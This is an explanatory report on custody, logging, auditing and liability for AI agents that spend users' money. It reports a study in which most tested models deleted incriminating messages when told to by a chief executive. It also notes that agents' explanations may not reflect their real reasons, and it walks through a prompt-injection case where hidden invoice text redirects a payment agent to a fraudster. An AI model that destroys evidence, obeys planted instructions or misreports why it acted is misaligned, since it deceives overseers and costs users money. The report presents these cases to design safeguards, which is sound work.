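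After Synapse collapsed, the FDIC proposed making banks responsible for these records. Under the FDIC's *Recordkeeping for Custodial Accounts* (2024), a bank would need a file in a standard format, with one row for each owner showing the balance and type of ownership. Another company could keep the file, but the bank would need direct and continuous access to it, even if that company went bankrupt. If another company kept the file, the proposal would also require daily reconciliation and a yearly independent check, according to Fenwick's *FDIC Proposes More Oversight on Custodial Deposit Accounts*.

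The proposal covers pooled accounts from which owners can direct payments to other people, so it would apply to most prepaid balances for shopping agents. It exempts accounts opened by brokers and investment advisers because other laws already regulate their records. That could be a serious gap, because Synapse moved customers' money through its own brokerage subsidiary, and the exemption might have excluded some of the accounts that prompted the proposal.

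The FDIC has not adopted the rule. In March 2025 it withdrew several other proposals but took no action on this one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Administration Outlook* (2025). The FDIC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities*, which listed its main plans for the year from autumn 2025, did not include it. A newer FDIC proposal on custodial deposits, issued on 17 November 2026, instead affects how banks can pay financial technology companies to run deposit programs, according to PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026).

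To reduce record-keeping costs at large banks, the FDIC also proposed in October 2026 to scrap a rule that makes 31 of them maintain systems to calculate insurance within 24 hours of a failure. The banks would supply data in a standard format and the FDIC would do the calculation (Gayed, 2026, *The FDIC Is Taking Back a Job It Handed 31 Big Banks*). Comments are due by 4 January 2027 (Bureaucracy Times, 2026, *Federal Register Watch*). Better systems at the FDIC would not solve the problem with pooled accounts, because nobody can calculate a user's share from records that name only the operator. Until a rule requires this, an operator can agree by contract to send its bank a daily file of owners and balances.

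### Records that outlast the operator

If an operator fails, the administrator needs records that can be used without it. British payment firms must maintain a "resolution pack" for this purpose. The administrator must be able to retrieve all of its documents within 48 hours of being appointed, and the latest reconciliations and the list of banks should be available immediately. The pack also includes records of what the firm owes each customer, its agreements with banks, and the names of the people who run the reconciliations.

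The pack must explain how to get information held by outside suppliers. The firm should also arrange for any computer systems it relies on to stay accessible after insolvency, an arrangement Synapse's trustee lacked.

Besides names and balances, the administrator will need an agent operator's file to show which account or wallet holds each asset, who can sign for it, which payments and refunds are in progress, and which breaks are still open. The file should also list every active mandate and payment token so that the administrator can cancel them. Otherwise, agents running on another company's servers could keep spending after the operator has failed.

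The operator should send a copy of its records to the custodian every day, because its own servers may go offline if it stops paying for them. The FDIC's format, with one row per owner, would be a sensible starting point. As the FDIC points out, a standard format also makes the records easier to move if a bank stops working with the company that keeps them.

The latest copy could still be a day old, so every bank payment should carry a code that identifies the user. If that copy shows that Ana had $600 at midnight, and the bank's records show a $50 payment with her code at 9 a.m., the administrator can work out that she has $550 left. Without the code, the bank's records would show only that $50 left the pool.

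Daily copies create a privacy risk because they contain users' names, balances and payments. The operator could encrypt them and leave the key with a law firm that will release it only to an administrator. The operator should test the arrangement at least once a year by asking someone outside the company to open the latest copy and calculate what 20 users are owed, without help from its staff.

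## Keeping a record of what the agent did and why

Suppose a user asks an agent for two nights in Lisbon, Portugal, for no more than $400, and the agent pays $372 for a hotel in Lisbon, Maine. Reconciliation may well reveal nothing wrong, because the amounts match. To explain the mistake, the operator needs a log complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct the payment without help from the agent or the operator's staff.

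### What to record for each payment

The table shows a complete entry for this booking, with fictional names and numbers. The last column gives the source of each item, because an item's reliability depends on who recorded it.

| Item | Sample entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Entry 48,213; payment P-7731; 2 December 2026, 14:03:52 UTC | Log software |
| User's authorization | Mandate M-118, version 3: two nights in Lisbon, Portugal, 11–13 December, at most $400 | User's approval app |
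| Model and instructions | Exact model version; prompt version 27; tool list version 9 | Gateway between the agent and its tools |
| Material the agent read | Search for "hotel Lisbon 11–13 December"; saved copies of six pages, including the listing for Riverside Inn, Lisbon, Maine | Gateway |
| Agent's explanation | "Well-rated hotel in central Lisbon, under budget" | Agent, unverified |
| Proposed payment | $372.00 to Riverside Inn, by card token ending 4021 | Gateway |
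| Policy engine's decision | Rules version 12: amount passed, expiry passed, new payee, so ask the user | Policy engine |
| Human approval | Approved at 14:03:31; the screen showed "Riverside Inn, two nights, $372" | User's approval app |
| Custodian's receipt | Card issuer authorized $372.00 at 14:03:44 | Card issuer |
| Message shown to the user | "Your Lisbon hotel is booked." | Operator's app |
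| Hashes | Previous entry: 7be1…c904; this entry: 20d5…8fa6 | Log software |

A stranger can work out what went wrong from this entry. The user specified Portugal, but the agent's search left out the country. The policy engine had no rule about location, and the approval screen showed no address. The operator could fix the last two problems quickly, and neither would appear on a card statement.

Version numbers matter because operators often change their prompts and rules. If an operator added a location rule the day after the agent made a booking, an investigator who saw only the current rules would wonder why they hadn't stopped it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) includes the policy version even in its minimal record.

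A draft standard from the IETF (2026), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards, requires logs that let someone reconstruct an agent's behavior. The minimum fields include the agent, the user it acts for, the action requested, the decision and the time. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum fields omit details such as the recipient. A log with only these fields could show that the policy engine allowed a card payment, but not whom the agent paid.

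Software should save each item as it happens, because a crash can wipe out anything held only in the agent's working memory. It can seal the whole record once the payment has succeeded or failed. In the design by Blackburn and colleagues, nobody changes a sealed record, and a later refund or dispute goes into a new record linked to the first.

### The agent's explanation is a claim

The agent's explanation in the sample entry sounds reasonable until someone checks the hotel's address. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the choice. Lobstar Wilde's post about its own mistake got the currency wrong. A manipulated agent might also repeat a reason the attacker supplied. The explanation is still worth keeping as a lead, but an investigator should check it against the pages the agent read and the order it sent.

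Readers of agent records often fail to distinguish the agent's own statements from independent evidence. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three AI models examine records of coding agents' work. The models named the fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. It is safer for the log to label the source of each item than to leave readers to judge.

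Approvals need the same care. If an agent asks "Shall I book it?" in its own chat window and then records that the user said yes, the agent's record is the only evidence of that approval. Under the IETF draft, such a confirmation does not count as authorization unless a separate authorization server has issued a matching permission. This is why the approval in the sample entry comes from a separate app.

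### Keeping the agent out of the log

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that 12 of 16 AI models deleted incriminating messages in at least some simulated runs when a chief executive told them to. An agent should therefore not be able to write to the authoritative log or delete entries from it.

A gateway between the agent and its tools can keep a record that the agent can't alter. It copies each page the agent reads and each tool call it makes, and saves them in storage that the agent's credentials can't open. The log still includes what the agent says, but as the agent's statements rather than as established fact. The operator's managers should not be able to delete entries either, because people can also hide wrongdoing, as FTX's executives did when they concealed Alameda's debt.

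Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that runs the agent. Records can also have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the program rejected them and saved neither the calls nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the records looked complete. In a payment system, such a gap could hide that an agent first tried to send three payments.

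### A tamper-evident log

People are poor at spotting altered records by eye. Dai and colleagues showed annotators records, some with one detail changed. By majority vote, the annotators flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

A tamper-evident log makes many later changes easy for a program to detect. It does this by linking the entries in a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

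*h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))*

Here r(i) is record number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Computing a hash is easy, but finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. The first record uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash.

Suppose entry 2 records a payment of $372 and someone changes it to $272. The entry no longer matches its stored hash, h(2). If the person also replaces h(2), h(3) no longer matches, because it depends on h(2). Each replacement causes a mismatch in the next hash, through to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle also breaks the chain.

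*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 trials of five kinds of tampering with a chain that also used a secret key. The software detected every attempt. Each log had only ten entries, and detection follows from how such a chain works, so the trials mainly confirm that the program had no obvious bugs.

Someone with full control of an ordinary hash chain can change entry 2 and recompute every later hash. They can also cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes safety software for AI systems that design genetic sequences, explains that the chain alone can't reveal the missing entries, because the first 90 entries of a valid 100-entry chain are also a valid chain.

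The operator can make tampering with the log detectable by regularly giving an outsider, such as the user or the custodian, a copy of the latest hash and entry count. If someone later rewrites or shortens the log, it will no longer match the outsider's copy. The outsider has to be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept within the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator.

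*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that gives users signed checkpoints of this kind and also publishes checkpoints on a blockchain. In one configuration, it publishes a checkpoint after ten new records or when the oldest unpublished record is 30 seconds old. Someone could still alter the records added since the last checkpoint, so a policy engine could require a new checkpoint before releasing a large or irreversible payment.

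| Problem | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does an outside copy of the latest hash and entry count help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes, deletes or reorders old entries without recomputing the hashes | Yes | Not needed |
| Someone rewrites the log and recomputes every hash | No | Yes, for entries the copy covers |
| Someone cuts off the latest entries | No | Yes, for entries the copy covers |
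| A payment never reaches the log | No | No |
| The software records something false from the start | No | No |

Dai and colleagues demonstrated the last two problems. They made a coding agent's software leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

### A second record from someone else

To find missing or false entries in an agent's record, an investigator needs a second record made by someone else. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between the agent's software and the model. In their main test, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

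The custodian records every transfer from the account, which gives payments a second record, but there is usually no second record of the pages an agent reads. If the operator rents the model from another company, that company's copy of the inputs could serve as one. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's copies matched the separate ledger exactly. The operator would have to arrange for the provider to keep these copies, and private data could leak from them too.

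*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request should sign an encrypted receipt and file it in a public log. The user could then find a purchase that the operator never recorded, but only if the seller took part. Another draft submitted to the IETF would have an independent party hold the evidence, because operators can alter their own logs.

A second record also helps to test broad promises. If an operator claims that users approve every payment, a single payment without a recorded approval disproves the claim, as long as the approval records are complete. Confirming the claim is harder because, as Zhao shows, it takes both an approval for every payment and independent records that would reveal any unapproved one. If a server failure has destroyed an hour of approval records, an investigator may have to conclude that nobody can tell whether the user approved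 a payment made during that hour.

### Rules for brokers and algorithmic traders

The SEC and FINRA have no record-retention rules specifically for AI, according to a panel of securities lawyers and compliance executives in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, brokers must keep ledgers and many other account records for six years, and order records and business communications for three. They must store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that can recreate the original after any change.

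It is less clear whether these periods apply to an agent's prompts and tool calls. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, a law firm's commentary, recommends treating logs of tool calls and decision pathways as regulatory records under Rule 17a-4. But the compliance vendor Archive Intel notes that FINRA listed storing prompts and outputs only among practices a firm "may want to consider". FINRA also suggested tracking which model version a firm used and when, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

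According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests keeping detailed logs of agents' activity and denying agents access to trading or payment systems. A broker that offers trading agents can't deny them access to trading systems, so it has more reason to keep detailed logs.

EU rules for algorithmic trading come closer to what agents need. A firm must record when it made a material change to its trading software, who made and approved the change, and what it involved. High-frequency traders must also keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including canceled ones, for five years. A new prompt or model can affect an agent's trades as much as new code, so an operator should record those changes too. The operator should also use a fixed model version, so the model's developer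 can't replace it unnoticed.

Zhao reports that the EU's AI Act will require automatic logging for listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027. In finance, these uses are mainly credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, so an agent that shops or pays bills is probably not covered. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds that the Act does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

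### Privacy and the right to deletion

A complete log may show what medicine the user bought and include emails that other people wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this makes the log a valuable target for attackers. Operators should never log passwords or signing keys. For access tokens, the IETF draft recommends recording an identifier or hash instead of the full token.

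European privacy law gives people a right to have their data deleted, with exceptions for records the law requires and for legal claims. Those exceptions may well cover the record of a payment but not every page and email the agent read. However, deleting an entry from a hash-chained log breaks the chain.

An operator can avoid this conflict by encrypting the sensitive content, storing it separately and putting only its hash in the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes software that later erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry, so the chain still passes verification. The hash should also cover a random number that the operator erases along with the content. Otherwise, someone could work out a purchase by hashing likely combinations of shop and amount until one matched.

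After the deletion, the log still shows that the agent read a page and paid $372, but not what the page contained. The operator should therefore keep a copy of the page for at least as long as the user can dispute the payment. For an unauthorized bank payment in Britain, that is usually up to 13 months.

### Running the agent again

An investigator may try to reproduce the wrong booking by rerunning the same programs on the same inputs. This works for the policy engine, which should always give the same answer. If it doesn't, either the log is wrong or the rules have changed.

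Rerunning the model may not reproduce what happened, because its output is usually partly random. An agent that booked a hotel in the wrong Lisbon might book one in the right Lisbon on the second attempt. Even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how computers process a request can change the output. The developer may also have retired the model, and the hotel may have edited its page. The log therefore needs the model's exact output and copies of the pages the agent used.

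Repeated runs can still help identify a cause. Suppose the agent picks the wrong Lisbon in 30 of 100 simulated bookings with the original search, but in none when the search includes "Portugal". The missing word is then a likely cause. Seeing no faults in a set of runs is weaker evidence, because a fault that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

### Machine-readable records of authority

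An investigator also needs to know what the agent had permission to do when it acted. Blackburn and colleagues propose a versioned record of who may act for an organization, for what purpose and within what limits. Under their proposal, each permission given to an agent includes the name of the person who granted it and the version in force.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, proposing to register each agent under an identified person or company and attach machine-readable legal terms that software checks before the agent acts. A hotel or bank could then see who was legally behind an unfamiliar agent. But someone would have to run the register, and a condition such as "a reasonable price" is hard to turn into code. The paper lists testing the design in practice among the open questions.

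AP2's signed mandates are a narrower version of the same idea. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant and the payment processor also return receipts, which, together with the mandates, can serve as evidence in a dispute. The specification sets no retention period for them.

### Signatures that weaken with age

A signature is good evidence only while nobody else can forge it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement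 on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies had backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

A card payment settles within days, but its records may have to serve as evidence for years. The documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, describes stored mandates as evidence of the user's consent. If someone learns in 2029 how to forge the signatures on these mandates, they could create a false mandate dated 2026, and a user could plausibly deny having signed a real one. AP2 gives ECDSA, a widely used signature method, as an example of how merchants can sign a checkout. ECDSA is not one of the post-quantum standards, and the two companies have not said whether their findings affect it.

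Copies of the latest hash held by outside parties also help here. If a custodian received a hash in 2026 that covers a mandate, nobody can have forged that mandate in 2029. This depends on the hash function remaining secure, which seems likely, since one of the NIST standards relies on functions such as SHA-256.

Operators should add post-quantum signatures to their existing logs before the old signatures become unreliable. One new signature on the latest hash covers every earlier entry in the chain, so users don't need to sign again.

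## Outside audit and proof of holdings

The operator's own staff run its reconciliations and maintain its logs, so an outsider has reason to doubt both. An independent auditor can get evidence from the bank, the users or a blockchain, and can test whether the operator's controls work as described. The table shows the main methods.

| Method | What the auditor tests | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bank confirmation | Whether the bank's balance matches the firm's records on a chosen date | Usually once a year |
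| US surprise examination | Whether clients' money and securities are where the adviser claims | Once a year, on a date the accountant chooses without warning |
| UK client-assets audit | Whether the firm's systems were adequate all year, and whether it complied with the rules on the last day | Once a year |
| SOC report, Type 1 | Whether a service firm's controls have a suitable design and are in place | On one date |
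| SOC report, Type 2 | Whether those controls also worked | Over a period, usually 6 to 12 months |

### Confirming balances with the bank

In a bank confirmation, the auditor asks the bank for the balance and receives the answer directly. Peregrine's founder defeated this check by supplying a false address for the bank, so the auditor must also find the bank's contact details independently.

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and brokers, now requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or get other reliable evidence of it. The new standard applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It replaces one that was over 30 years old and predated most electronic confirmation.

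A correct balance doesn't show who owns the money or where it was the day before. The auditor should therefore ask whether the bank has any claim on the account, and look at transfers in the days before and after the confirmation date. If an agent uses the account, the auditor also needs the bank's list of every person, program and payment token that can move money from it.

### Surprise examinations

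An investment adviser with custody of clients' funds or securities usually needs an annual surprise examination, in which an independent accountant verifies those assets. In August 2025 the SEC charged an adviser for failing to get this examination, although the case involved no misuse of money, according to the compliance firm Vigilant (2025).

An examination can also miss a theft in progress. SFX, an American adviser to wealthy clients, paid their bills from their bank accounts, much as an AI agent might. Its president, Brian Ourand, stole from those accounts between 2006 and 2011 by writing checks to himself or to "cash" and by wiring himself money. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Santos, Postal & Company, P.C.* (2016), when clients did not confirm their balances in 2010, SFX's examiner checked one transaction per client, 26 in all. He always chose the first of the calendar year,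 regardless of size or recipient.

A thief who knew this method could have avoided the first transaction. Even a random sample of 26 payments has only about a 23% chance of including any of 20 thefts hidden among 2,000. The examiner also didn't realize that Ourand could authorize payments. SFX told the examiner about the theft in October 2011, but his firm still issued a clean report the following February.

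SFX repaid its clients, and Ourand was later ordered to give up $671,367 and pay a $300,000 penalty, according to the SEC. The examiner and his firm accepted suspensions without admitting the findings.

An agent's payments are recorded electronically, so an examiner can check all of them against users' mandates, instead of just a small sample, and flag any that went to the operator's staff. The examiner can then contact the users concerned, and a random selection of others in case someone has falsified the mandates.

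### Annual client-assets audits in Britain

British payment firms that hold customers' money have needed a more detailed annual audit since May 2026. The British audit regulator's *Interim Guidance on Payment and E-money Safeguarding Assurance Engagements* (FRC, 2026) explains what the auditor must report to the FCA. The auditor gives one opinion on whether the firm's systems were adequate throughout the period and another on whether the firm complied with the rules on the last day. The auditor must also list every known breach, however small.

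The auditor has to consider whether an insolvency administrator could quickly identify and return customers' money. If the firm relies on software to follow the rules, checking transactions may not be enough. The auditor may also have to test the software's controls, such as a policy engine that stops the operator from spending users' money.

This audit doesn't apply to a firm that has held no more than £100,000 of customers' money at any time over a period of at least 53 weeks, so an operator holding £90 for each of 1,000 users could be exempt. Firms that only initiate payments are also exempt. This may include operators with delegated access, even though their agents could still send users' money to the wrong people.

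Client-assets audits have been part of British investment regulation for much longer, and they have missed some very large failures. For seven years, JPMorgan Securities moved client money overnight into unsegregated accounts at its parent bank. The amount at risk ranged from $1.9 billion in 2002 to $23 billion after Lehman's collapse, according to Fortune's *JPMorgan hit with record fine* (2010). The auditor, PwC, had told regulators each year that the money was safe. It admitted that it lacked enough evidence for those reports and paid a £1.4 million fine, according to The Irish Times' *PwC fined £1.4m for UK audit failure*.

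The daily sweep put clients' money into interest-bearing accounts. An agent operator might be tempted to do the same with balances left idle overnight, so an auditor should trace the money through a full day and night.

Auditors also sometimes find a breach and fail to report it. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) censured the accounting firm MacIntyre Hudson for omitting 25 breaches from four reports on two clients. The breaches included mixing customers' money with the audited company's own and building "internal" records from outside data, which undermines reconciliation. The auditors knew about six of the 25. They left out four of those because they wrongly thought they didn't have to report breaches the client had fixed or would soon fix. No consumers lost money, and the FCA did not impose a fine.

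### Reports on a service firm's controls

An operator may rely on another company to keep its ledger or run its policy engine. That company can hire an accountant to produce a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report for its customers and their auditors. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts, such as whether the ledger records each payment correctly. SOC 2 covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

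A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date but does not test whether they work over time. Suppose an operator requires two employees to approve any change to users' spending limits. A Type 1 report could confirm that the software had this setting on 30 June. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also check changes made over a period, usually 6 to 12 months, and might find that one employee had approved 15 of them alone.

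A SOC 2 report that covers only security doesn't show whether an agent's payments are correct. It also isn't a certificate, as an AICPA executive explains on the Journal of Accountancy podcast. The AICPA is the professional body for American accountants and sets the standards for SOC reports.

Some accountants now use automated platforms to produce SOC 2 reports in large numbers. In May 2026 the AICPA warned about reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The AICPA advised reviewers who see signs of trouble to compare several reports from the same accounting firm, often about five, because copying is hard to spot in a single report.

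The warning followed accusations against Delve, a startup that sells compliance software. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), published anonymously in March, accused the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions. *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* (Shnider, 2026) reports that the alleged evidence includes nearly identical risk assessments for almost 500 companies, though Shnider works for a competing assessor. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. If the accusations are true, the reports are worthless, however good the underlying standard is.

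The AICPA has since proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027. Auditors of British payment firms already have to assess the independence and skill of whoever wrote a SOC report before relying on it.

### Proof of reserves

A crypto firm can publish evidence, known as proof of reserves, that it holds enough coins to cover what it owes. The firm shows that it controls certain blockchain addresses, usually by signing a new message with each address's key. It also commits to a list of users' balances in a hash tree, which lets each user check their own balance without seeing the whole list.

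Suppose an operator owes four users a total of 1,000 stablecoins. It combines their balances in pairs:

| Part of the tree | What the operator hashes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana's account code, a secret random number and 500 | 500 |
| Ben | Ben's account code, a secret random number and 300 | 300 |
| Carla | Carla's account code, a secret random number and 150 | 150 |
| Dev | Dev's account code, a secret random number and 50 | 50 |
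| First pair | Ana's and Ben's hashes and balances | 800 |
| Second pair | Carla's and Dev's hashes and balances | 200 |
| Root | Both pairs' hashes and totals | 1,000 |

The operator publishes the root hash and the total of 1,000, and shows that its addresses hold at least that many coins. To check her balance, Ana needs her own random number, Ben's hash and balance, and the second pair's hash and total. She recomputes her own hash, then the first pair's, then the root. If her result matches the published root, the operator has included her 500 coins in the total. She learns that somebody has 300 coins, but not that it is Ben.

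If the operator leaves out Dev, the total falls to 950 and the operator can hide a shortfall of 50 coins. The other three users' checks still succeed, and only Dev can notice. On a larger platform, if the operator leaves out 100 users and each has a 1% chance of checking, there is a 37% chance that nobody notices. A dishonest operator could reduce the risk of being caught by leaving out people who haven't logged in for years. It could also add a fictional user with a negative balance to lower the total, so the checking program should reject any negative number.

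The tree also leaves out debts to anyone who isn't a user. Suppose the operator holds 1,000 coins but has pledged 600 of them to a lender. The proof still shows user balances as fully backed, but the lender may be able to take the 600 if the operator fails to repay.

A proof of holdings may include coins the operator has borrowed. An operator that owes users 1,000 coins but has only 600 can borrow 400, publish its proof and return the borrowed coins the same day. Every signature and hash in the proof is valid, but the operator then has 400 fewer coins than it owes. Random, unannounced checks make this harder, and an auditor can look for large transfers just before and after each one. The auditor would still need to see the operator's loan agreements.

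The accounting firm Mazars stopped producing proof-of-reserves reports for crypto companies in December 2022, citing concern about how the public understood them. Proof of reserves is still useful alongside an audit because users can catch errors that an auditor's sample might miss.

Proof of holdings could work particularly well for agents, because the user's phone can check the balance automatically every night. The checking app should come from someone other than the operator, because an operator that controls the app could make it always report success. An operator that holds dollars can use the same hash tree for its debts to users and have the bank confirm how much money it holds.

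### Testing an agent

An auditor can test a policy engine far more thoroughly than the model it controls. If the engine has eight rules that each pass or fail, there are 256 combinations, and a program can try them all in seconds. The auditor should also test values just above and below each limit. For example, a $400 limit should allow $400.00 and refuse $400.01. The tests should also include payments that arrive together.

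These tests are useful only if they cover the engine that handles real payments and no payment can bypass it. The auditor therefore has to inspect the settings of every account, including accounts held by the operator and its affiliates, to find exemptions like the one FTX gave Alameda.

Nobody can try every request or web page that a model might receive, so an auditor can only sample its behavior. Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

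*Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n*

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

The real failure rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test alone can't show that. An operator would need about 30,000 trials without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that a million payments would bring no more than about 100 mistakes on average.

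The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If an auditor repeats 30 booking tasks 100 times each and the agent always does the same thing on a given task, there are only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. The tasks should also include situations that put pressure on the agent, such as the unreachable targets in the simulation by Ling and colleagues.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so random trials don't predict how an agent will handle an attack. An agent might handle 3,000 ordinary web pages correctly and still obey one page that an attacker has spent a week perfecting. Auditors should therefore hire testers to attack the agent, and report how many attempts the testers made, what tools they had and how much money they could have taken. Even a strong result applies only to the attacks they tried, so the operator still needs a spending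 cap.

A new model can behave differently even if the operator changes nothing else, so auditors should treat a model update as a change to a control. The FRC's sample audit opinion says that later changes to systems or controls may affect the opinion's validity. This caveat matters more for agents than for most accounting software. If an operator switches to a new model every month, a test in March is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in October.

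The operator should rerun the full set of policy-engine tests after every change, since this takes little effort. It should also repeat the sampled tests and attacks before letting a new model move money, and may need to do so after changing a prompt or adding a tool. The audit report should name the exact versions tested so that users can tell when it is out of date.

### Certificates for AI agents

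The best-known certificate for agents is AIUC-1, from the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and error prevention, according to Fieldguide (2026), which makes agents for auditors and has earned the certificate.

An operator could meet ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI, by having good policies and assigning responsibilities clearly, but that doesn't show whether a particular agent's safeguards work. AIUC-1 adds technical testing of the agent itself, according to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells AIUC-1 assessments.

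Early certificates give users little information about agents that spend money. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's certificate covers an agent that interviews the firm's own staff to collect their expertise. A KPMG executive said that certification doesn't eliminate risk. BlackLine's certificate is more relevant. According to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the company announced in November 2026 that it had the first certified agentic platform for financial operations. But businesses use such platforms mainly for accounting, which is different from giving an agent a consumer's savings.

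Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering for AI systems and agents in October 2026. The offering combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Combining the two makes sense for payments because an agent that resists planted instructions can still lose money if an employee can switch off its spending limit.

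Neither part replaces a check of the money, because an agent could resist every attack in the test while its operator secretly spent users' deposits. When an operator holds users' money, they also need evidence from the bank and a full list of what the operator owes.

### When the operator pays the auditor

The operator usually chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems risks losing the client. Better standards don't remove this conflict. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticizes KPMG for approving the accounts of three American banks shortly before they failed in 2023. It blames weak regulation of auditors in particular. Those audits covered the banks' accounts, not customers' money held in custody, but the banks also paid their auditor.

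Agent certificates create further conflicts of interest. AIUC wrote the standard and also provides insurance for agents (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*). An insurer that pays for failures has good reason to want strict tests, but a company that wants its certificate widely adopted has a reason to make it easy to earn. KPMG, whose own agent has to meet the standard, has joined the group of more than 250 security leaders who help shape it. The group's experience may well improve the tests, as long as people without certified products can also propose and approve them.

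Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* notes that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software. An operator that rents a model may be unable to give its auditor more access than any customer has. The auditor can still test the agent from outside, but the audit report should state what the developer withheld.

Britain reduces the conflict somewhat by requiring auditors of payment firms to follow independence rules and report to the FCA. The auditors must also list every breach, which leaves them less room to bargain with the client over what is serious enough to mention. For agents that no regulator covers, the custodian could choose the auditor and receive the full results directly, while the operator pays a fee fixed in advance. The operator could then complain to the custodian about the findings, but it could not replace the auditor or hide failed tests.

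## Who bears the loss

Suppose a florist in Leeds with four employees lets an agent pay the shop's invoices, up to £1,000 each, from the shop's own bank account. A flower grower emails an invoice for £900. A fraudster has broken into the grower's email and added hidden text telling any AI system that reads the invoice to use different bank details. The agent pays the fraudster, who empties the receiving account within the hour. The florist still owes the grower £900, because paying someone else doesn't settle the debt.

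*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, discusses an almost identical case and finds that current rules don't make clear who bears the loss. The fraudster owes the money, but the police will probably never find him, which leaves the florist, the two banks, the operator and the model's developer. Which of them pays depends on the country, the type of payment, and whether the account holder is a consumer or a business.

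### Britain: what the florist consented to

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, using whatever procedure the payer and the bank have agreed. The bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem.

The bank would probably argue that the florist let the agent pay invoices and that the agent paid one. She could reply that she never agreed to pay a stranger. RUSI points out that permission to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose recipients, and that the rules don't make clear which permission a customer grants by setting up an agent.

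Her position also depends on where she recorded her limits, because consent under the regulations depends on what she agreed with her bank. If she gave the bank a list of approved accounts, a payment to any other account lacks her consent. If the list exists only in the operator's app, and every order from the agent counts as hers under the bank's terms, the bank has a much better case.

The UK Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* is unlikely to help the florist. The court held that a bank has no duty to question a customer's own clear instruction, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving it. But a bank must make inquiries if someone else gives the order on the customer's behalf and there are reasonable grounds to suspect that person of fraud. A court would have to decide whether an order from software is the florist's own instruction. Even if it is not,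 a single £900 payment rarely looks suspicious enough to trigger the duty.

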